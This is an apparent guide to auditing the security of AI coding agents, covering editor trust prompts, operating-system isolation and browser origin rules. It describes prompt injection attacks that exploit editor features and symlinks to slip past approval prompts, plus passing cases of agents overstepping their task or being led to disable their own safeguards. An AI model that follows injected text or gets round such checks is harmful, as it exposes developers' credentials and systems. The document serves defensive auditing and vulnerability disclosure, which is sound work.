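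Microsoft returned to something like the abandoned design in version 1.126, released on 24 June 2026. According to Visual Studio Code (2026), new folders now open in Restricted Mode with a banner, so the user can look at the code before deciding whether to trust the folder. Restricted Mode disables agents and blocks the terminal by default, because a shell can run scripts from the project as it starts. Even trying to list the project's tasks prompts a request to trust the folder.

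However, some projects never open in Restricted Mode. When a user trusts a parent folder, that trust covers everything inside it, including projects downloaded later. According to Visual Studio Code's documentation, the editor also automatically trusts some managed environments, such as GitHub Codespaces, which are cloud development machines.

### What one grant of trust covers now

VS Code has four trust boundaries, according to Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*:

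| Boundary | What the user's trust permits |
|---|---|
| Workspace | using agents; running tasks, debugging and project settings that can execute code |
| Extension publisher | installing and running that publisher's extensions |
| MCP server | starting the server and offering its tools to the agent |
| Network destination | sending requests to that site |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools such as databases. An MCP server is the program that provides the tools, and it often runs on the developer's own machine.

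The four boundaries are not independent. A project can include a file that lists MCP servers, and those servers inherit Workspace Trust. Visual Studio Code's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* says they can start without a separate prompt. A developer who trusts a folder just to get autocomplete working therefore also allows the project to start programs and supply tools to the agent. Servers configured elsewhere can require separate approval, and can require it again when their configuration changes.

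Older product comparisons may give VS Code too much credit here. *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by the security firm Mindgard, held it up as a model for other vendors, quoting documentation that said users had to confirm any new or changed server in a workspace. The current documentation describes no such confirmation for servers in a trusted project. Visual Studio, a separate Microsoft editor, now comes closer to the behavior Mindgard praised. It compares a server's configuration with a trusted baseline at startup and asks the user to review any change (GitHub, 2026).

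Trusting a project's authors is also not enough to make an agent safe, because the agent reads bug reports, web pages and tool output, much of it from people outside the project. A developer can be right to trust their colleagues' code and still have an agent that follows a prompt injection in a customer's bug report. Microsoft advises keeping a project in Restricted Mode until someone has reviewed it for malicious content, but that review can only cover text already in the folder. Microsoft also acknowledges in its documentation that trust "doesn't certify that every result or action is safe".

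### An ordinary edit that starts something

In December 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk published a set of findings called IDEsaster, named after the IDE, or integrated development environment, an editor with tools for building and running code. Over six months he had found more than 30 vulnerabilities in over ten products, including GitHub Copilot and the AI editors Cursor and Windsurf. The flaws had received 24 CVE identifiers, reference numbers in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Marzouk told The Hacker News (2025) he was most surprised that several general attacks worked against every AI editor tested.

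In each attack, injected text steers the model into using a tool it is allowed to use, typically one that edits a file. An editor feature much older than the agent then responds to the edit by fetching a web address or running a program. The editing tool and the older feature both work as intended, so, as with Hardy's compiler, a reviewer could read either piece of code and find nothing wrong with it.

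Marzouk found this with three types of feature. The first is the remote schema, a description of what a data file should contain. The editor downloads the schema to check the file, and the download request can carry private data out. The second is a setting that names an executable, as in the earlier example of an agent that changes a linter's path. The third is the multi-folder workspace, which opens several folders as one project with its own settings and can also lead to running code. Requiring approval for terminal commands does not prevent any of these attacks.

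Resilient Cyber, summarising an interview with Marzouk, traces the class of flaws to the base layer that many AI editors share. This explains how one researcher could find so many in so little time. It also means that a vendor can write its agent carefully and still ship the flaw, because the dangerous feature comes from that shared layer. The counts measure how widespread the attack paths are, but not how often a given model would follow the injection that starts the attack.

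Several vendors fixed the flaws and published CVEs, while Anthropic addressed the findings for its agent Claude Code with a security warning in its documentation. The warning protects only users who read it and change how they work.

VS Code gained a relevant defence during the months of Marzouk's research. Since the release described in Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), its agent has asked for confirmation before editing certain files. By default, these are files in common system folders, files outside the project, and dotfiles, whose names begin with a dot and which often hold settings. However, ahacker1 (2026) reported in May, in *RCE in VSCode Copilot Chat*, that one of Copilot's editing tools could bypass the confirmation. Microsoft also warns in its current guidance that the check doesn't reliably cover changes made by commands and other tools, and that modes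 with automatic approval can skip it.

CVE counts are a poor guide to how many such flaws exist. *Microsoft Foundry Toolkit for VS Code*, by the security firm Tenable, describes a Microsoft extension in which the path of the Python interpreter could lead to arbitrary code execution. Microsoft decided in April 2026 not to issue a CVE, so a search of the CVE catalogue would have missed the flaw. Microsoft's reasons included that few users had triggered the feature and that extensions update themselves, but Tenable objected that automatic updates may not be mandatory.

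Marzouk proposes a design principle called "Secure for AI". Editors were not built with autonomous agents in mind, so their makers should review each existing feature for ways an agent could misuse it. For example, a setting that names a program is reasonably safe when only the developer changes it, but it needs review once software that reads strangers' text can change it too. Marzouk also advises giving each of the agent's tools a narrow scope. A tool for editing source code, for instance, need not be able to write to the editor's settings.

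Narrow tools have an advantage over a list of protected files because nobody can complete the list. Daniel Imms of the VS Code team has said that the editor's core can't determine everything that trusting a folder enables, since extensions "could do all sorts of things". If the editor's developers don't know which files might trigger a program, they can't mark them all as sensitive. A tool that can write only to named source folders doesn't depend on that knowledge. The agent could still use it to put harmful code into an ordinary source file that the developer might later run, so someone has to review the changes as well.

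### Configuration that acts before the user decides

Some failures are simpler and involve no mistake by the model. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that the security firm Check Point found in Claude Code, which developers run from the command line. All three came from configuration files that are stored in the project and copied with it. In two of them, the configuration took effect before the user had decided whether to trust the folder.

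In one of these two flaws, a project's own settings could approve its MCP servers in advance, although Claude Code was supposed to ask the user before starting them. In Check Point's test, a server's command ran before the user could read the trust dialog. The other flaw let a project redirect Claude Code's network traffic, which sent the user's API key, the credential for Anthropic's paid service, to an attacker before the user had answered the dialog. An attacker with the key could read, change and delete files stored with the service by anyone on the victim's team.

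The remaining flaw took effect after the user had trusted the folder. It involved hooks, commands that run automatically at set points in an agent's session. The trust dialog's text referred to executing files "with your permission", and Claude Code did ask before running ordinary commands, so the researchers expected a second prompt before the hooks ran, but none appeared. Anthropic fixed the three flaws between August and December 2025, each within about two months of being reported. Commands from project servers now wait for the user's approval, and Claude Code sends no API requests until the user has confirmed trust.

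A similar case involved Cursor's command-line agent. The agent has a feature that lets it work in a separate copy of the project, meant to keep it away from the developer's own working files. Mascellino (2026), in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*, reported that this feature ran a setup command from the project before asking whether the user trusted the project. The command also ran outside the sandbox, even if the user had explicitly switched the sandbox on. Manifold Security reported the problem on 20 July 2026, and three days later Cursor moved the command behind the trust prompt. According to Manifold, the command still ran outside the sandbox in August.

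Cursor then closed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory. One of its reasons was that the user must first clone or open an attacker's project. Manifold replied that cloning projects is what the product is for. Cursor had also treated a very similar flaw with the same precondition as a serious vulnerability in 2025. Manifold's case seems much stronger, because a trust prompt exists for projects that might be hostile, and a vendor can't dismiss a failure of the prompt on the ground that the project was hostile.

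Plugins have had a comparable problem. In September 2026, researchers at AIR Security disclosed Plugin4Shell, which affected Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Plugin marketplaces tie each plugin to a specific reviewed version. According to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026), the agents requested that version but never verified that the code they received matched it. A user could therefore make a sensible decision to install a reviewed plugin and still end up running different code.

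### Who is responsible after trust is granted

In January 2026 the security company Jamf described attackers who persuaded developers to open malicious projects in VS Code, often as part of a fake job application. Once a developer trusted the folder, the editor ran the project's tasks, which installed malware. Critics blamed the editor in a long online discussion, where Imms answered them, as reported in Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks*.

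Imms argued that Workspace Trust is the protection against this attack and that the victims had switched it off. An editor must run a project's code to provide features such as testing and autocomplete, so a user who trusts a malicious folder would still be exposed even if automatic tasks were turned off. Anyone in doubt could stay in Restricted Mode. At some point, Imms wrote, "it's really on the user" to heed a large warning. Others in the discussion doubted that users understood the warning, and one had used VS Code for years without knowing exactly what Restricted Mode was.

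Microsoft had already applied the same reasoning to an agent. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that a file's name could inject instructions, because Copilot Chat added the project's file names to the prompt. In Tenable's demonstration, the agent then ran a script from the project that sent a file's contents to an outside server. The attack did not work every time, and some steps needed the user's approval. Microsoft replied on 3 October 2025 that this was not a security vulnerability and that the behaviour matched the intended design of Workspace Trust. Tenable reproduced the attack later that month and noted that there would be no fix.

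According to Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* (2025), Windsurf gave a milder version of this answer to the same kind of attack. It considered the problem "somewhat mitigated" by Workspace Trust, because its AI chat is unavailable in a folder the user has declined to trust.

The argument works better for Jamf's case than for Tenable's. Jamf's victims had read, or could have read, a warning that the editor might run the folder's code, which it did. Tenable's case involved a file name, which isn't code and which few people would think to review as if it were. Imms acknowledged part of this difficulty, writing that AI had complicated everything in this area and that a malicious project could now consist of an injection in a plain text document. Reviewing the project first may not help much. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (July 2026) reported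 a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN in which a project that looked clean could still expose Claude Code to prompt injection and give an attacker remote control.

Mindgard found that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all kept trusting a folder after its configuration had changed. If a user approves a folder in January and an attacker compromises a colleague's account in March, the attacker can change the configuration so that a new program runs the next time the user starts the agent, without another approval. Mindgard reported this to the three vendors in February 2026, and all of them closed the reports. Anthropic argued that trusting a workspace means trusting its future contents too, with code review as the safeguard. OpenAI worried that repeated prompts would cause approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve.

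Mindgard proposes that the agent store a fingerprint of each file that can start a program, and ask again only if the fingerprint changes. These files rarely change once a team has set up its project, so the agent would seldom need to ask. That largely answers OpenAI's objection, and Codex already computed such a fingerprint for its own configuration. Cursor fixed a closely related flaw within thirteen days in 2025, and Visual Studio's baseline check works in much the same way. It is still uncertain whether a developer who sees the new prompt will recognise a malicious change.

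It also matters what the user learns when the question comes up. In Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (2026), the security firm Adversa AI compared the trust dialogs of four command-line agents. All four could start a project's MCP servers as soon as the user accepted, and all preselected the answer "yes". The dialogs differed in how much they disclosed:

| Agent | Mentions the project's MCP servers | Lists each server |
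|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | no | no |
| Copilot CLI | no | no |
| Cursor CLI | yes | no |
| Gemini CLI | yes | yes |

An earlier version of Claude Code's dialog warned about these servers and offered to open the project without them. Anthropic declined Adversa's report because it regards accepting the dialog as consent to the whole project configuration. Adversa doesn't dispute that policy but objects that the dialog's question refers to files "here", while a server runs with the user's full access to the machine.

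The consent argument fails on continuous integration servers, which automatically build and test each proposed change to a project. Claude Code runs there without a screen, so it shows no trust dialog. Adversa demonstrated that a proposed change could start an attacker's program and expose the server's credentials without any user giving consent.

Even a specific approval can rest on wrong information. In July 2026, the security firm Wiz published *GhostApproval*, a test of six assistants using symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another file. Some assistants asked the user to approve an edit to a harmless-looking project file and then wrote to a sensitive file elsewhere on the machine, which could give an attacker lasting remote access. Claude Code's model identified the real target in its reasoning, but the approval prompt didn't show it. Windsurf and Amazon Q Developer wrote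 the file before the user could answer, and Augment didn't ask for approval.

Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed their products. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the reports but not released fixes by the time Wiz published. Anthropic rejected the report, arguing that the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. It later told Wiz that Claude Code had warned about such links since version 2.1.32, released nine days before the report. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected and says the warning is present from 2.1.173 onwards. Perhaps the first warning missed the case that Wiz tested. Testing an installed version would show whether it warns the user in that case.

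These cases support a fairly narrow form of the vendors' argument. A user who could inspect a folder and then trusted it bears some responsibility for the code it contained. That responsibility doesn't extend easily to a later change that nobody pointed out or to a file that the prompt misidentified. It also depends on giving people a real chance to look first. The editors have moved towards the critics on this point. Imms doubted in early 2026 that VS Code would ever open every folder in Restricted Mode, but new folders have opened that way since June. Zed, the maker of another editor, adopted the same default after a report from Mindgard.

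The new default still leaves developers to choose between reading an unfamiliar project's code unaided and trusting the project before examining it. Asking an agent what the project does would be a natural first step, but Restricted Mode disables agents.

### What to check

An auditor can test most of this with harmless files, a log of the processes that start, and a network monitor.

1. Open an unfamiliar project and see whether it starts in Restricted Mode. If it doesn't, look for a trusted parent folder, an automatically trusted environment, or a session launched with Workspace Trust turned off.

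2. Record every process and network request before answering the trust question. If a command from the project runs at this stage, or a credential leaves the machine, the boundary has failed, however the vendor classifies it.

3. Read the project's tasks, hooks and MCP server commands, as Microsoft advises, and compare them with what the trust dialog discloses. Do the same for plugins, and confirm that the installed code matches the reviewed version.

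4. After trusting the project, change a harmless server definition in the way a colleague's update might. Restart the agent and note whether it asks again.

5. Try a harmless edit to a protected settings file with each tool that can write files, including the terminal. Repeat this in every permission mode the team uses. VS Code's agent sandbox covers commands but leaves the built-in file tools outside, so a result for one says little about the other.

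6. Check that each approval prompt shows the file's real location after following any links, and that the file stays unchanged until the user answers.

7. Make ordinary edits to data files and settings, and watch whether the editor fetches an address or starts a program. Use the team's normal set of extensions, since a clean installation lacks the features they add.

8. If the editor contains a browser, apply the browser audit to it as well. Smith (2026), in *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets*, reported in November that malicious pages could exploit the embedded browsers of five coding tools, including VS Code and Cursor, to steal credentials and reach local files. Some pages could even persuade an agent to disable its own safeguards.

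9. Repeat the tests for each agent and each place where it runs. VS Code can host Claude and Codex as well as Copilot, but those two can't enforce the controls that a company sets for Copilot. Approval and sandbox settings on the developer's machine don't configure cloud sessions either. On a continuous integration server, find out who, if anyone, decides that a proposed change is trustworthy before the agent reads it.

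10. Write down the exact version tested and ask the vendor directly about known reports. Cursor's fix of July 2026 had no advisory and did not appear in that month's changelog, so a team could easily still be running the older build.

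## Auditing an agent inside an operating system

When a developer trusts a project folder, the editor may start programs from it, but those programs aren't confined to the folder. They can usually open any file on the computer that the developer can open, because the operating system normally limits access by user account.

### An agent in the user's own account

A local agent and any programs it starts normally run under the account of the person who launched the agent. Suppose only Ana's account may read or change a letter. When her word processor opens the letter, the operating system checks the account of the requesting process against the file's permissions. When her agent opens it, the system makes the same check and gets the same result. The check doesn't distinguish the agent from Ana because it uses only the account, which they share.

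Besides access to files, the agent receives environment variables, as every process does. These are named values passed on by the program that started it, and developers often keep access keys in them. The agent also uses the computer's network connection, so on an office network it may be able to contact internal servers that outsiders can't reach.

An audit starts with the account the agent's process runs under. The auditor then lists the files that account can read, the environment variables the agent receives and the servers it can contact. It is best to run the listing commands through the agent's own terminal tool, because an ordinary terminal window may have different access.

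An agent can misuse this access even when no attacker is involved. In an example from Microsoft's October 2026 announcement *Microsoft Execution Containers*, a developer asks a coding agent to update a website. The agent needs to read the production server's configuration to understand how the site runs, but it may decide that changing the configuration is the quickest way to finish, and the change may break the live site. The developer's account permits the change because the developer sometimes has to make such changes. Microsoft concludes that an agent "cannot be its own security authority".

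If an agent shares Ana's account and deletes a file, the system attributes the deletion to her account, and someone investigating a month later may be unable to tell whether she did it herself.

### How macOS finds the app behind a request

Apple's macOS adds a check, called Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), that depends on the app as well as the account. TCC has existed in its current form since 2018, according to *Permissions, privacy and TCC*, an explainer from Eclectic Light Company, an independent site about Macs. It can only narrow what file permissions allow, so even Full Disk Access, the broadest privacy setting for files, doesn't let an app open a file that the user's account isn't allowed to open.

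TCC protects certain places, but Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* reports finding no complete official list of them. The usual ones are the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, iCloud Drive and other cloud storage, removable and network drives, and Time Machine backups. These don't include the hidden folders where command-line tools often keep settings and credentials, so an auditor should check those separately.

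In macOS 26.4, a request to read a protected folder goes through these steps, according to the same article:

1. A process asks to list the folder's contents or to open a file in it for reading.
2. The request goes to a system service called `sandboxd`, which asks TCC whether the app has approval.
3. TCC identifies the app responsible for the process. If the process has no graphical interface of its own, TCC traces it back to an app that has one.
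4. TCC looks up earlier decisions about the responsible app and checks the app's signature and other properties. If the user hasn't yet decided, macOS can show a dialog.
5. TCC returns its answer, and `sandboxd` allows or blocks the read.

The tracing in step 3 is necessary because a command-line tool has no window in which to ask for consent. For most tools run in Terminal, the responsible app is Terminal itself, so a command-line agent started there has whatever access Terminal has. If Ana gave Terminal Full Disk Access last year so that a backup script would work, an agent she installs today gets the same access without asking her. She can't withdraw it from the agent alone, because the setting covers every tool she runs in Terminal. Eclectic Light Company advises against leaving Terminal with Full Disk Access for longer than necessary, since a single flawed or malicious tool could abuse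 it.

A parent app is normally responsible for its helper programs, so an agent started from a code editor's built-in terminal would probably have the editor's access, which may differ from Terminal's. The same agent on the same Mac could reach different folders depending on where the user launched it, so an auditor should repeat the folder tests from each place people launch it.

macOS treats a file differently if the user picks it. When someone chooses a document in the Open dialog, a separate system service displays the list of files, and the app gets the chosen one without a privacy prompt. Double-clicking a document or dragging it onto an app works the same way. This is close to the capability that Hardy wanted for the compiler, because one action both names the file and grants access to it. An agent that finds and opens files by itself doesn't use this route, so it depends on the broader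 folder permissions.

Eclectic Light Company's two articles disagree about whether TCC restricts writing to protected folders. The explainer states that TCC should block an app from saving to one without the user's consent or a deliberate choice in the Save dialog. The later account of macOS 26.4 reports that TCC restricts only reading, and that a small test app could write wherever the user's file permissions allowed. The test is the stronger evidence. If its result holds for the version under audit, refusing an agent access to Documents stops it from reading the files there but not from adding one. An auditor can check this by asking the agent to save a harmless file in a folder it can't read.

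Attribution to Terminal follows a predictable rule, but drewolbrich, a developer on Apple's forum, described a more confusing case in the February 2026 post *Xcode 26.3 Claude Agent can't access Desktop folder*. Xcode, Apple's code editor, offered Claude both as an ordinary coding assistant and as an agent. The assistant could read files on the Desktop when the developer attached them to a chat. The agent triggered a permission prompt for the same folder. The developer refused it by accident, and after that the agent could not read the attachments.

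The developer then looked for the agent in the Files and Folders settings to reverse the decision, but the agent wasn't listed. macOS had recorded it by the location of its program file, inside a support folder for Xcode. Apple's command for resetting permissions didn't accept that location as an app name, so the developer deleted the entry from the privacy database by hand, then restarted TCC and Xcode.

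This is one person's report about one version, and the developer's mistake was to refuse access, so no data was exposed. But if the developer had allowed access by mistake, the settings page would presumably have been no more help in withdrawing it. The recorded location also included the version number 26.3, so a decision might not carry over to the next release. An auditor can test whether access can be withdrawn by granting it, finding the agent in the settings under a name that a user would recognise, withdrawing access there, and confirming that the agent can no longer read the folder.

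### A separate account in Windows 11

Microsoft has tried giving the agent its own account. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025) describes this design for Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and scrolls in Windows apps. The agent runs under a separate standard account, which has no administrator rights. Windows can then give the agent different permissions from the user's through access control lists, which record the accounts that may use each file or folder. Ana can share a folder with the agent and later stop sharing it, as she might with a colleague who uses the same computer.

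The agent also works in its own Windows session, with its own desktop, which Microsoft calls an agent workspace. According to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), a separate session keeps an agent away from the user's desktop, clipboard, open windows and input devices. This makes it harder for the agent to type into the user's programs or show the user a fake dialog. Windows treats the agent much like another user. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) lists a known issue in which someone who shuts down the computer during an agent's task may see the warning "Someone else is still using this PC."

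Separating the agent's identity from the user's also improves the audit records. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) introduced an agent ID, distinct from the user's, for auditing each of the agent's actions. Administrators can follow these actions with the event logs and account tools they already use for people, according to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025). Microsoft's stated principles also call for a tamper-evident log, but only as something Windows "should" be able to provide.

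The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so enables it for everyone who uses the computer. It lets Windows create the accounts and workspaces in which agents run, but contains no AI itself.

Access to personal files has changed since the first preview. Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* quoted the support page as it stood in November 2025. With the feature on, Windows gave agents read and write access to the Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Videos, Pictures and Music folders if they needed it. Microsoft's wording left it unclear whether users could control this access. In December, Microsoft said that newer preview builds ask the user for consent by default when an agent requests these folders. A settings page for each agent offers three choices: always allow, ask every time, or never allow.

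The choice still covers all six folders together (Windows Latest, *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files*, 2025). If Ana wants an agent to sort her holiday photos, she must also let it read and change her tax returns in Documents. Under Microsoft's principles, privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". A permission that covers six folders and may last indefinitely doesn't meet that standard.

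### What a separate account leaves open

A separate account keeps the agent out of most of the user's profile. According to Microsoft's preview documentation on MCP servers, tools that run in an agent session can't directly access the user's settings, credentials, open apps and windows, or any files the user hasn't shared. The agent should therefore start without the logins in the user's everyday browser, much as it would in the separate browser that Trail of Bits recommended.

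Access to the six folders brings back much of the risk. Downloads often contains files from strangers, any of which could carry a prompt injection. Documents and Desktop hold private data. According to the same documentation, a tool in an agent session can also use the internet. In Trail of Bits' terms, the agent then has a path in for injected text, a path to private data and a path out. A leak by this route would break no rule about accounts, because the user agreed to share every file involved.

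An agent with write access could also alter a spreadsheet in Documents or leave a program on the Desktop. If the user later opens either file, it opens under the user's own account, outside the agent's workspace. The separate account can't prevent this, so someone has to review what the agent changed. Backups of the shared folders would also help if the agent's account can't write to them.

Agent accounts need no consent to open any folder that all signed-in users can open, such as the public folders on a shared computer. By default, they can also use any app installed for all users without consent. Microsoft suggests installing an app only for particular users to keep agents away from it. An auditor can find these gaps by signing in to a second, ordinary account on the same machine and checking what it can open.

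Consent to share files can also cover more software than the user expects. Windows records the permission for the host app, the program the user deals with directly, rather than for each MCP server behind it. Suppose Ana's assistant uses one server to edit documents and another to look up train times. If she approves file access because the document server needs it, the timetable server can read the same folders.

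Some servers don't run in the agent's account. In the preview, servers packaged as MCP bundles can't run contained, and a Windows setting for testing lets them run with reduced protections. Developers can also distribute a server unpackaged to have it run in the user's own session. The auditor should therefore check each server's account as well as the agent's.

Microsoft warns on the support page that prompt injection is still a risk in the workspace, and that an injection in a document or an app's interface could lead an agent to send out data or install malware. It also warns that models may make things up and behave unexpectedly, and asks people to understand the security implications before turning the feature on.

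### From agent workspaces to execution containers

Microsoft began rolling out Copilot Actions to Windows Insiders, who test early versions of Windows, on 17 November 2025 (Microsoft, *Copilot on Windows*, 2025). In June 2026 the support page still described the setting as experimental and in preview. The page's text had last changed in December 2025, so it recorded no change to the folder permissions in the first half of 2026.

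Most of what Microsoft has announced since then concerns a different product, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which enforces limits that a developer or administrator sets on an agent's access to files and the network. Microsoft released MXC as an early preview in June 2026. It includes several kinds of isolation, which differ in whose account the agent uses. Process isolation runs code in the user's own environment under restrictions, while session isolation runs it in a separate session under a distinct account. Microsoft recommended process isolation for coding agents because developers need quick responses.

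In June, Microsoft warned in the project's README that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". Some policies MXC generated were too permissive, and session isolation was experimental and needed a preview build of Windows.

MXC became generally available in October. *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that agents including Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw supported it, and that Claude Code would follow. The policies that let companies manage MXC containers through Intune, Microsoft's device management service, were still due "soon". *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT* (Noureen, 2026) reported that Microsoft presented MXC as a framework for governing agents at its Ignite conference on 17 November.

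An auditor should check the release status of MXC and the agent workspace separately, because the workspace may still be in preview even though MXC is generally available. The auditor should also check whether June's warning still applies to the kind of isolation the agent uses.

Separate accounts for agents aren't standard on Windows either. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* described a coding agent that runs in the user's session. Its tool calls and generated code can run in containers, and Windows can tag its processes so that administrators can attribute their activity. Microsoft promised that Entra, its identity service for organisations, "will help" distinguish the agent's actions from a person's. A product can therefore support MXC and still run under the developer's account. A quick way to check is the Windows Task Manager, which shows the user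 name for each process.

### Screen control and declared functions on phones

Copilot Actions operates apps through their screens. Windows also has agent connectors, which are MCP servers that let an app or system tool offer specific functions to agents. Phones have both designs too, and the choice matters a lot there because phone operating systems normally keep each app's data separate from other apps.

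On Android, an accessibility service can read what other apps display and perform taps and gestures in them. Google's developer documentation describes these services as a way to help people with disabilities, and the user must turn each one on in the phone's settings. An agent with this access can operate an app whose developer never planned for agents, because the app generally responds to the agent's taps as it would to the user's. The text it reads can include messages from strangers. Since Android 14, developers have been able to mark parts of a screen as sensitive, which hides them from services that don't declare themselves to be accessibility tools. This protects only the parts that developers mark.

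With declared functions, the app's developer decides in advance what an agent may ask for. Google's AppFunctions, introduced with Android 16, and Apple's App Intents both work this way. To add an appointment, for example, the agent supplies a title and a time, and the calendar app creates the entry. The agent doesn't need to see the rest of the calendar. On Android, an app needs a specific permission to call other apps' functions. Apple lets developers require the user to unlock the device or confirm an action before it runs.

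Declared functions narrow an agent's access, but they don't stop prompt injection. A calendar app can check that a requested time is valid, but not whether it came from the user or from text planted in an email. A function that returns messages or search results can also bring a stranger's words into the agent's context. Still, an auditor can read the list of functions and sort them by data path, as with a browser agent's tools. Screen control provides no such list, because the agent could use any button it sees.

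### The designs compared

The account, the responsible app and the permission to call a function are all forms of identity, and each determines how precisely someone can limit an agent or investigate it afterwards:

| Design | Identity behind a request | Data within reach | Withdrawing access | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in the user's account | the user | all that the account can open | stop the agent; restricting the account's files also restricts the user | the agent's actions appear as the user's |
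| Command-line agent in Terminal on macOS | the user's account, with Terminal as the responsible app | the account's files, except protected folders that Terminal may not read | change Terminal's access, which affects every tool run there | the account and Terminal don't single out the agent |
| Agent workspace in Windows 11 (in preview in June 2026) | the agent's own account | resources open to all users, plus six personal folders with consent | for each agent, all six folders at once | the agent's actions appear under its own account |
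| Phone agent with screen control | the agent's app, acting through other apps' screens | whatever those apps display | turn off the service | taps and typing, unless the agent keeps a fuller record |
| Phone agent with declared functions | the agent's app, as the caller | what the functions accept and return | withdraw the permission to call functions | the app providing the function can record each call |

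Of the three desktop designs, the Windows workspace gives the agent the clearest identity, but its log can show only that the agent made a change. To learn whether the user asked for the change or a file in Downloads prompted it, an investigator would also need a record of the user's request and of everything the agent read before acting. An auditor should check whether the product keeps such a record and whether the agent's account can alter it.

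## Rules that limit which websites' data an agent may combine

An agent with its own operating-system account may be unable to open the user's files, but the account doesn't separate websites inside the agent's browser. If the user logs in to a bank, a shop and a mail service there, the agent can read all three and copy text from one to another. To limit this, the browser needs rules that distinguish between websites.

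Three published designs adapt the same-origin policy to AI agents. Trail of Bits proposes that an agent stop contacting websites once it has read from several. Chrome's Agent Origin Sets restrict an agent to the sites it needs for its task. SOPGuard, a research system, records which site each piece of text came from and asks the user before the agent types it into another site.

Scanning each page for planted instructions and keeping the agent away from hostile pages would be simpler, but none of the five detectors tested by Wang and colleagues, who built SOPGuard, kept both missed attacks and false alarms low. They tested the detectors on five kinds of site, using 100 pages with planted instructions and 100 clean pages from the real web for each kind. BrowseSafe missed between 41% and 64% of the hostile pages. WebSentinel missed at most 1%, but it wrongly flagged between 6% and 44% of the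 clean pages. A detector also can't help when nobody has planted anything, as when a user asks for a summary of a page and the agent includes content from another site's frame.

### A list of origins for each conversation

Under Trail of Bits' proposal, the browser keeps a list of origins for each chat session. It adds an origin whenever a tool loads a page or the user attaches a file, and every file counts as an origin of its own. The length of the list determines what the agent may do next:

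- If the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere.
- If the list has one origin, the agent may send requests only to that origin.
- If the list has two or more origins, the agent may not send any requests.

The last rule is strict because any page in the conversation may have influenced the model's actions, and the firm considers it impossible to determine which page did. An agent that has read a hostile page and the user's tax return can't send the return anywhere. The browser only has to count origins to enforce the rule, so the rule holds even if the model follows the injected instructions.

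Web search needs special treatment because its results contain text from many sites and the search terms can leak data. Trail of Bits recommends treating search as a tool with several origins that the agent may use only while its list of origins is empty. Taken literally, this means the agent can't open any of the results, because the search has put several origins on the list. It would have to answer from the results page alone.

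The proposal doesn't mention embedded frames, and neither way of counting them works well. If a page with another company's advertisement counted as two origins, opening an ordinary news site would immediately disable the agent. If it counted as one, a hostile page could still collect the contents of a frame inside it, as in the attack on Atlas.

The rule also doesn't cover what the user types, because typed text has no origin. A user might mention their home address and later ask the agent to summarise an attacker's page. The list then contains only the attacker's origin, and the rule permits requests to it, so text on the page could still get the agent to send the attacker the address. Chat memory raises a similar problem, because a new session's list would have to include the user's bank if the agent remembers a bank page from last week.

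Trail of Bits presents the rule as a long-term idea that needs further research and careful design, and gives no test results for it.

### Sites the agent may read and sites it may change

Chrome's design starts from the task. As Parker described it in December 2025, the browser builds up its lists as follows:

1. The planner, the model that reads pages and chooses actions, proposes an origin that it wants to use.
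2. A gating function decides whether that origin is relevant to the task. This function doesn't see untrusted web content, so text planted on a page can't address it directly.
3. If the function approves, the origin joins one of two sets for the session. The agent may only read from a read-only origin, but it may also click and type on a read-writable one.
4. The browser withholds content from origins outside the sets. If a page embeds a frame from such an origin, the model doesn't receive the frame's text.

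Data can therefore move from any origin in the sets to any writable one. With *r* read-only origins and *w* writable ones, there are *w*(*r* + *w* − 1) permitted routes between different origins. One read-only origin and one writable origin give a single route, from the read-only origin to the writable one. Two writable origins give two routes, one in each direction.

The planner may use the contents of any additional pages the user shares with the agent, but it still needs the gating function's approval to add an origin. Chrome also classifies calls to non-website tools as reads or writes and checks that they suit the task.

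Opening a page can also leak data through its address. Before the agent opens an origin outside the readable set, a variant of the User Alignment Critic, a second model shielded from web content, judges whether the origin is relevant to the task. It also vets any new origin that a page sends the browser to on its own. If the agent's model wrote the address, conventional code must also confirm that the address is known and public. An address with someone's account number added shouldn't pass, so this check can stop a leak even when the site is relevant.

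### What Chrome enforces now

The first release was simpler than the design. Parker wrote that it tracked only the read-writable set, because Google wanted to see how people's tasks interacted with the limits before adding more. The agent could act only on listed origins, but there was no separate list of the origins it could read.

A few weeks later, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in their browser audit that Gemini in Chrome read embedded frames from other sites. The full design would have hidden a frame unrelated to the task. The simplified release probably explains the result, but the frames may instead have counted as content the user had chosen to share, which the design lets the agent read, because the researchers were asking about pages they had open. They also wrote that it was unclear how Chrome determines relevance, or how well its decisions withstand malicious input.

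Google's most recent description, from August, is less detailed. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) writes that Chrome limits an agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task" and stops a compromised agent from acting arbitrarily on unrelated sites where the user is logged in. The article covers where the agent may act but doesn't mention the read-only set or hidden frames. It also describes data-loss rules in the paid Chrome Enterprise Premium that can block transfers of sensitive data to public language models, whether a person or an agent attempts them.

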